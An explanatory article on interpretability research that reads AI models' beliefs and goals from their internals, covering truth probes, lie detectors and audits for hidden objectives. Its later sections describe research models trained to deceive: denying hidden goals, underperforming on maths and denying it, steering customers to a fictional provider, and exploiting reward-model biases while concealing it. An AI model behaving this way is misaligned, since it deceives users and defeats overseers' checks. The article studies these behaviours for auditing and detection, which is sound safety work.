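# Reading an AI agent's beliefs and reading its goals from its internals

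## What it means to read a belief or a goal inside an AI system

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network is doing in terms a person can follow. Much of it studies the numbers the network computes as well as the answers it gives. People hope to use it to learn what an AI system takes to be true (its beliefs) and what it is trying to bring about (its goals). These questions have become more pressing as companies deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with little supervision. An agent can describe its beliefs and goals in plain English, but the description may be mistaken or dishonest. So far researchers have had more success checking an agent's beliefs than its goals.

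### Activations and probes

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations differ for every input. The network computes them layer by layer as it processes a text, and each layer produces a list of them, often thousands long, for every word or word fragment. Nobody decides in advance what any of these numbers will represent.

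A probe is a way of finding out. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations in some layer differ between true statements and false ones. The researcher runs the model on several hundred statements of the kind "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", saves the activations from each run, labels each set true or false, and fits a formula to them:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

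Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations. The fitting procedure chooses the multipliers w₁ to wₙ and the constant b so that true statements score high and false ones score low. Researchers call this a linear probe because the formula only multiplies and adds. They then test the probe on statements not used in the fitting.

Researchers deliberately keep these probes simple. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a more complex probe can compute the property itself, or even find it in noise, so its success reveals little about the model. They recommend a check introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019), which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A score of 95% on true and false labels is very little evidence about the model if the same kind of probe scores 90% on random labels.

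Accuracy is the share of test statements the probe gets right. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy requires someone to choose the score above which a statement counts as true, and that it can mislead when one class is much bigger than the other. If 95 of 100 test statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 95% accurate even though it can't tell true statements from false ones. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation. Guessing would get 0.5, as does the probe that always answers "true".

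The probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reached AUROCs of 0.7 or more when distinguishing benchmark prompts from prompts taken from ordinary conversations. With random multipliers in place of the trained ones, the AUROC stayed close to the chance level of 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

### Information that is present and information the model uses

A high score shows that the activations contain the information, or that it is "decodable", but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a listener can judge a car's speed from the pitch of its engine, though the pitch does not move the car. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks incidentally encoded linguistic properties that their task did not need.

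To learn whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to alter that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They can remove the activations' component along the probe's direction, or they can copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the second run's output moves toward the first's. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used the second method on a vision network that counts shapes in an image, and found that the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which activations affected the answer. In the last layers, a probe on the parts of the image containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations between images with different counts did not change the answer. The swap did change the answer in the middle layers, where the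 probe did poorly.

Truth probes show the same gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, when the model was instructed to answer deceptively about factual statements. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and deleted small sets of them. Deleting sixteen features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's output flipped the true-or-false answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 such features flipped 27%. Deleting sixteen features that weighed heavily in the probe alone flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features behind the probe's score therefore have some effect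 on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

For someone who relies on an AI agent, a belief is a state that represents how the world is and guides the agent's actions accordingly. Using the word does not imply that the agent is conscious. A probe by itself can give evidence that a state represents something, but not that it guides the agent's actions. That may be enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain it. Someone who relies on an agent also needs evidence that the state guides what the agent does.

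### The same proposition, believed or wanted

Researchers can know what an internal state is about without knowing whether it works as a belief, a goal or something else. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this difficulty using the philosophical term "propositional attitude". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is how someone relates to it. A person can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and will act differently in each case.

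Suppose an interpretability team finds that an agent advising a government is representing a war between two neighbouring countries. The agent may be forecasting the war, trying to cause it, or supposing it in order to estimate how many refugees would need housing. Finding that the concept of war is active does not show which of these the agent is doing. As Chalmers notes, active concepts alone do not even determine which proposition the system is representing. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

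Beliefs and goals also differ in what should change when they don't match the facts. A firm's stock list and its order form may both contain the line "forty office chairs". If the building holds only thirty, the stock list is wrong and someone should correct it, but the order form isn't wrong, and someone should buy ten more chairs.

None of this requires that AI systems have minds. Chalmers proposes a looser notion under which even a thermostat qualifies, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. The paper's long-term project is thought logging, in which a separate system would take in the facts about an AI system's computation and print a running list of its attitudes. A sample log from a game of chess lists, in order, the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move,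 and the move itself.

Only one of those four entries is a belief. A reader who had only that entry would know that the system expects the queen move to win, but not whether winning is its goal. A system trying to lose to a child could hold the same belief and avoid the move for that reason.

Chalmers remarked in early 2025 that research of this kind had paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and, sometimes, knowledge. This is partly because training a probe requires labels. A researcher can look up whether Paris is in France, but has no similar reference for a model's goals. Chalmers did not see an obvious way to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. He also noted that probing relies more on the information a state carries than on how the system uses that state, a distinction that also divides philosophical theories of content.

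There may also be no single correct log of an agent's beliefs and desires. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, revives the philosophers Quine and Davidson's argument that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well. For example, an agent that orders expensive chairs may want comfort and know the price, or may want to save money and be wrong about the price. The objection is strongest against the view that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make best sense of it. The abstract leaves open that defenders of this view could find stricter constraints on interpretation, and that others could reject the view.

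### Four things that go by the name of goal

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) identifies two features that most formal accounts of goals share. Goals direct behaviour rationally toward an outcome, and they combine with knowledge of the world, so that behaviour changes when the knowledge does. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to find water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot was seeking the water, while one that keeps going there was following a habit.

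AI researchers use the word "goal" for at least four different things. For example, a firm might tell an AI agent to buy forty office chairs for under £8,000.

That task is the *instructed goal*. It is written in the prompt, where anyone can read it, but the agent may not follow it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), some agents managing a share portfolio stated a goal that combined the assigned one with a rival one, such as holding both highly profitable shares and low-emission ones.

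The *plan* is what the agent is about to do, such as ask three suppliers for quotes, compare them and place the order. Researchers can already read simple plans. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming tasks. They used the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, to obtain a description of the next task. The description was correct about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens (word fragments) before the code for the task began. Copying the same outputs from a Python program into a C++ one made the model carry out the Python program's next task in C++ up to 96% of the time, so the model was using this information.

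The paper calls what it found a goal, but the prompt listed the tasks, and further experiments suggest that the model keeps going back to the list to work out what remains. In the firm's case, that would be like learning that the agent is about to request a quote, but not why it favours one supplier over another. The experiment also shows how a deletion test can mislead. Blocking those 122 heads' access to the task description hardly impaired the model, because it had other routes to the same information. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads.

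A *disposition* is a standing tendency that shows across many tasks. For example, the agent might praise whatever the purchasing manager suggests, whether chairs, software or catering, and so lean toward the chair the manager happened to mention. It can do this without having flattery as a goal. Chalmers raises this possibility about a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and labelled "sycophancy". The feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but it could reflect a character trait rather than an explicit goal of being sycophantic, or even a concept of sycophancy.

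A *final preference* is what the agent favours for its own sake and would pursue in new situations. If the agent orders chairs from a supplier because that supplier is cheap, it will switch when the prices rise. If it favours the supplier's success for its own sake, it will find other reasons to place the same order, and it will also tilt the terms towards the supplier when the firm asks it to draft a stationery contract. A single order of chairs can look identical in both cases. A final preference may also be inactive when the researcher examines the agent. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which would be in a network's activations, from standing ones, which would be in its weights. The next step of a plan is active almost by definition, but a preference about suppliers may not affect the activations until a supplier comes up.

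### A firm and its purchasing agent

In the economic theory of delegation, which long predates AI agents, a principal hands over a task and an agent carries it out. Economists study what the principal loses when the agent has different aims and knows or does things the principal cannot see. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies that theory, along with the law of agency, to AI. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and asks what the agent may do to reach that goal, what it has to report, and whether it may hand parts of the job to other agents.

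The firm buying chairs has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its agent has read hundreds of customer reviews that the firm has not, and may have learned that the cheapest chairs tend to break within a year. Economists call this hidden information. The firm also can't tell whether the agent compared twenty suppliers or took the first one it found and reported a thorough search, which economists call hidden action. Neither would harm the firm much if the agent wanted exactly what the firm wants, but the firm cannot be sure of that either.

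The usual remedies are to design incentives, monitor the agent and penalise misconduct. Kolt argues that these might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale no human employee could match. Reading internals would be a new kind of monitoring. A reliable reading of the agent's beliefs would show the firm what the agent has concluded about the chairs. It might also expose some hidden action, since an agent that contacted one supplier presumably represents that fact. Eliciting latent knowledge is the research problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report, when the person asking cannot check the answer.

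If the firm could verify what its agent believes but had no comparable way to verify the agent's goals, two questions would follow. The first is whether goals are harder to read than beliefs because of what goals are, or only because researchers have spent less effort on them and have lacked the labels. The second is how useful verified beliefs would be to the firm on their own, when the agent may still want something different from what the firm wants.

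## Probing experiments on what models represent as true

Most experiments on the beliefs of AI systems use facts that the researchers already know, so that they can compare what a probe recovers with the facts. Researchers sometimes also alter the model's internal state to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Probes do well on simple facts and worse on anything that takes several steps to work out. It is also hard to tell whether a probe is detecting beliefs or something that usually accompanies them.

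### An Othello board inside a network

Othello is a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

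The researchers trained a probe to recover the board position from the activations, square by square. The probe succeeded, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, because the probe was nonlinear, it might have computed the position itself instead of finding it in the network.

A causal test makes that less likely. Li and colleagues altered the activations partway through the computation until the probe's output matched a board that differed in one square. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

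Later work showed that a linear probe was enough. Li and colleagues had missed the linear representation because they looked for black and white discs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Shifting the activations along the linear probe's directions also changed the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that, with these labels, a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network.

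The board state comes close to being a belief in the full sense, since it represents how the game stands and guides the network's moves. Researchers have since run similar tests on agents in grid worlds. But these are small, closed worlds in which anyone who knows the rules can work out the correct label for every square, whereas language models deal with statements about almost anything.

### Searching for truth without labels

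Reading a model's beliefs would be most useful for questions the researcher cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find truth in a model's activations without labeling statements as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

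It starts from a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write the question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the model's activations for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activations from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No". Without this step, the probe could succeed just by noticing which word came last. Finally, they fit a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", the fitting procedure minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

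consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a total loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Neither loss uses the correct answers or determines which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways round and kept the higher accuracy.

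"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS, a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards "Yes" or "No", and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt didn't mislead most of the other models, so their results couldn't show whether CCS keeps working when a model's answers go wrong.

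Properties other than truth also behave consistently under negation. If most people in the West believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could have an equally low loss. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives this example among others. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related problem. After CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", it tends to find the most prominent remaining difference in the activations, which may not be the model's knowledge.

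### Truth directions and the word "not"

Training probes on labelled statements avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) did this with statements about subjects such as capital cities and animals, and their probes reached high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the datasets had no negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated statements. They found that CCS was fragile in the same way.

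Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built cleaner datasets to find out whether a better probe was possible. The datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers, with negated or opposite versions of each. The models were from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. For one simple probe, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the "truth direction". In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have so little in common that the probes were probably using truth, or something close to it.

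The probe might instead detect how likely a piece of text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of the datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Negated statements are an example, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that ending makes the statement false.

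They also tested whether the models used the truth direction. They showed a model a statement about a Spanish word, asked whether it was true or false, and shifted the model's activations along the direction as it read the end of the statement. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about as accurately.

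The direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test even though it predicts truth poorly, and this remains unexplained. A shift that changes the model's verdict is therefore weaker evidence of a truth representation than it first appears.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, for why a model trained to predict the next word would keep track of truth. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps with prediction. The researchers trained a one-layer network on artificial data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false, at which point its predictions improved. If large models learn the same way, the "truth direction" may partly reflect whether a text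 seems reliable rather than whether the model accepts a particular claim.

The problem with negations depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

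An AUROC of 0, unlike one of 0.5, means that the probe ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together would do this, since Paris and France belong together even in the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data also worked on negations.

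Poulis and colleagues traced the change by separating the difference between the model's representations of true and false statements into two parts, one that reverses when the sentence contains "not" and one that stays stable. At layer 7, the reversing part explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable part about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and after that the stable part dominated. A probe's failure on negations at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a more general representation at another.

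Harder statements were a more lasting problem. The probes worked on two facts joined by "and" but struggled with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, when the model could no longer just check whether both were in the country. Similarly, probes worked for arithmetic with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but those trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

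The truth direction depended even on the wording of the prompt. When "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" came after it, the direction was almost at right angles to the one found for the statement alone. When only the question was added, the direction stayed close to the original.

Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of the low scores may mean that the model had not formed a view for the probe to find. A small model that reads (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 may not have finished the calculation by the final full stop. Poulis and colleagues also note that truth might be encoded in a way that a linear probe would miss. These probes do best on questions that people can look up, but a firm buying office chairs would rather know whether its agent expects them to last five years, a judgment that draws on many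 facts.

### What a representation needs to count as a belief

Economists have ways to find out what people believe. One is to offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, and see which bet the person takes. Another is to pay for forecasts under a rule that rewards people most for reporting their true probability estimates. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein point out that neither works well on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside the model. They have no such access to a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

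- **Accuracy.** What the probe reads should mostly be true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** The readings should respect logic. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a statement should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
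- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

Azaria and Mitchell's probes met the accuracy requirement on their own data but failed the coherence requirement. Burns and colleagues built a form of coherence into their method, but many properties other than truth are also coherent, so this is not enough to identify truth. Othello-GPT's board state does well on accuracy and use, though a single board game barely tests uniformity. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions have the best overall record, since they are accurate, handle some negations, carry over between subjects and affect the model's verdicts. Herrmann and Levinstein still found weak evidence against uniformity in that work, because the direction sometimes differed even between statements about cities and their negations. The results on counting, arithmetic and prompt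 wording add to the doubt about uniformity.

Use is the hardest requirement to test. Marks and Tegmark showed that shifting a model's activations changes whether it calls a statement true. Herrmann and Levinstein mean use more broadly, to include how a model chooses between options. Suppose a model is asked what to take on a rainy walk and can choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation to choose.

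This test works because the prompt says that the walker doesn't want to get wet. What someone does depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would behave quite differently. To predict what a model will do after its beliefs change, the researcher has to assume something about its goals.

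### What the model believes, what is true, and what people would say

For a statement like "Paris is in France", these three are the same, so a probe trained on such statements could be tracking any of them. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate truth from common belief because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Testing the probe on statements where the three differ would show which one it tracks.

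Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created cases in which a model gives wrong answers despite having the knowledge to correct them. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for example, models prompted with "Bob" were trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so they should label 37 + 15 = 62 true and 37 + 15 = 52 false.

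The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer is correct, and then tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would make Bob's errors, while one that had learned to read the model's knowledge would still give the correct answer.

The probes were still mostly right. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% is the AUROC expected of a probe that follows Bob and 100% is the AUROC expected of one that follows Alice. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, which is closer to the situation of someone who can check only an AI's simpler claims. The best method then scored 75% on average, but only 40% on science questions. CCS, trained without labels on all the examples as its inventors intended, scored 15%. The probes carried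 over best in the middle layers and less predictably in later ones.

This is good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, the probes' task was easier than it could have been, because the models had learned to answer differently for Bob but nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding the right answer from a probe. The labels were also the true answers, so the experiment did not test whether a probe would disagree with the facts when a model is sincerely mistaken, as a probe for its beliefs ought to.

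A more recent experiment, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), used the model's own opinion as the label. The researchers asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, kept only the questions on which a model chose the same letter every time, and took that letter to be the model's belief. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer, which the model sometimes followed. Finally, they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and compared the probe's scores for the two. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, their most flexible probe detected almost perfectly whether the model had departed from its earlier answer.

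A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two replies, could do the same. The probe did better only in some of the smaller models. The researchers could therefore have learned nearly as much from the larger models by asking them, though this doesn't make the probe's reading wrong.

The possibility that a probe tracks what people would say is harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that researchers need statements whose truth is settled to train and test a probe, and that for those statements the truth is also what most reference works report. Researchers can't use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or a claim about the effects of climate change in 2050, because nobody can label them with confidence. Yet these may be the Questions where people most want to know what a model thinks.

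### Lie detection and the problem of labels

Lying ordinarily means saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. A lie detector for AI would therefore have to read what the AI believes and, strictly speaking, whether it intends to deceive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of examples, one with instructions for the model to be honest and the other with instructions to be deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a response. When they corrected it, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026),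 such probes also tend to flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly be distinguishing creative writing from factual writing.

These figures depend on the lies being labelled correctly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a typical rule, applied to the Liars' Bench dataset. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule assumes that the model still held its usual belief when it gave the wrong answer.

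Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such assumptions are often hard to justify. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believes and intends. A model told to play a character may temporarily adopt the character's beliefs. One trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex without believing it. Cooney and colleagues build on this argument, adding that the problem makes testing lie detectors partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies they can already expose another way.

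Cooney and colleagues' own solution was to train models to reveal their beliefs in their written reasoning while denying them in their answers. One such model treats every user as a woman. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "allée", the feminine form. Asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then says it has no information. To check that this was more than a memorised routine, they gave the male and female versions of this model new tasks in which gender mattered only indirectly. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the supposed belief 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older Qwen 3.5.

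The researchers made 13 of these models, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Probes that had worked on instructed lies did much worse on these models. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and a new probe, trained on answers to the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they picked up some of the information, but the threshold for flagging a lie was in the wrong place. Another AI model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

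Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got better results a few months later. They set intention aside and looked only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They accepted any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it;
- the model says it when the pressure to say otherwise is removed;
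- the model could not have done well in its training without taking it to be true.

Most of their examples relied on the first, so that anyone could label them by reading the conversation. This let them assemble 163,016 labelled conversations and train more complex probes, some of which took input from several layers and many words at once.

They tested these probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models, and on one of their own, by asking each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. The probe had to tell false denials from honest ones. Its AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a fixed belief about the user's gender. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities of its replies, again worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods.

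The exception was a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English and to deny it, for which the AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right and the label wrong, because the model did not really believe it had this goal when they asked. In support, they found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Their explanation is plausible, but the labelling problem returns, because when a probe and a label disagree, either may be wrong, and deciding which takes further evidence.

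The eighth model's makers trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe identified the model's false denials to business customers almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. A firm that questioned its purchasing agent from a test account might therefore get an honest "no", even though the agent favours one supplier whenever it handles a real order.

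Leaving intention out made it possible to label lies at scale, but it also limits what a detector can reveal. Suppose the purchasing agent tells the firm that a supplier has never delivered late, and a probe shows that the agent believes otherwise. The firm now knows not to trust the statement, but it doesn't know why the agent made it. The agent may have been promoting the supplier, flattering the manager who chose it, or following an instruction planted on the supplier's website. The false statement and the agent's belief about late deliveries would be the same in all three cases.

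## Experiments that search model internals for goals and preferences

Researchers can't look up a model's goals the way they can look up a fact, so some have trained a goal into a model and challenged other researchers to find it. Some have also had models make thousands of choices and inferred the models' preferences from the pattern. Plans are easier to check than goals or preferences, because the model usually carries them out moments later.

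### A goal planted on purpose

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's replies as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit those mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this deliberately and keep it secret.

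*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the model's training. In the first stage, the model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were not, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal this.

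That left five preferences the model had only read about. A model that aimed to please reward models would act on these too, whereas one that had only learned 47 habits would ignore them. The first model would combine its aim with whatever it knew about reward models, as Abel and Ho's account of goals requires. If the training worked as intended, the planted objective is more than a disposition and comes fairly close to a final preference.

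Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But people can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and when Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate how well the agent works, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing it.

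Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one recognisable topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented Oxford documents but failed with one that wasn't. The tool may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data. If so, it would be little help to a firm that buys its purchasing agent from a vendor and never sees that data.

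### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that can do without the training data. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first takes the activations at one position in a text and writes a description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training reduces the average value of

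loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list of activations, V(h) is the description, R(V(h)) is the reconstruction, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The training needs no human-supplied labels. A description that lets the second network rebuild the activations must carry much of the information in them, but the formula doesn't require it to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both networks on summaries of ordinary text.

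To audit the reward-pleasing model, the researchers trained an autoencoder on text that did not include the Oxford documents, but it started from the model's own weights, so it had some implicit knowledge of those documents. An AI agent questioned the model and read the autoencoder's descriptions. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found this described as a known bias of reward models. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a software vendor's blog post, gives success rates of 12% to 15% with the descriptions and under 3% without them. Agents that could search the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents, often found the documents almost immediately, and the descriptions then added nothing.

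An agent won this game if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, which is a fact about the model's beliefs. The auditor still has to infer the goal of pleasing reward models from what the model knows and does, though the inference is reasonable here. The result also depended on the layer. The output of autoencoders trained about two-thirds of the way through the model included references to particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not to reward models.

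The descriptions often contain false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of how much this matters, using 40 conversations. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore clearly match the right activation and still be wrong about what the agent is trying to do. A single false claim can be enough, such as saying that the agent favours the cheapest supplier when it favours a particular one.

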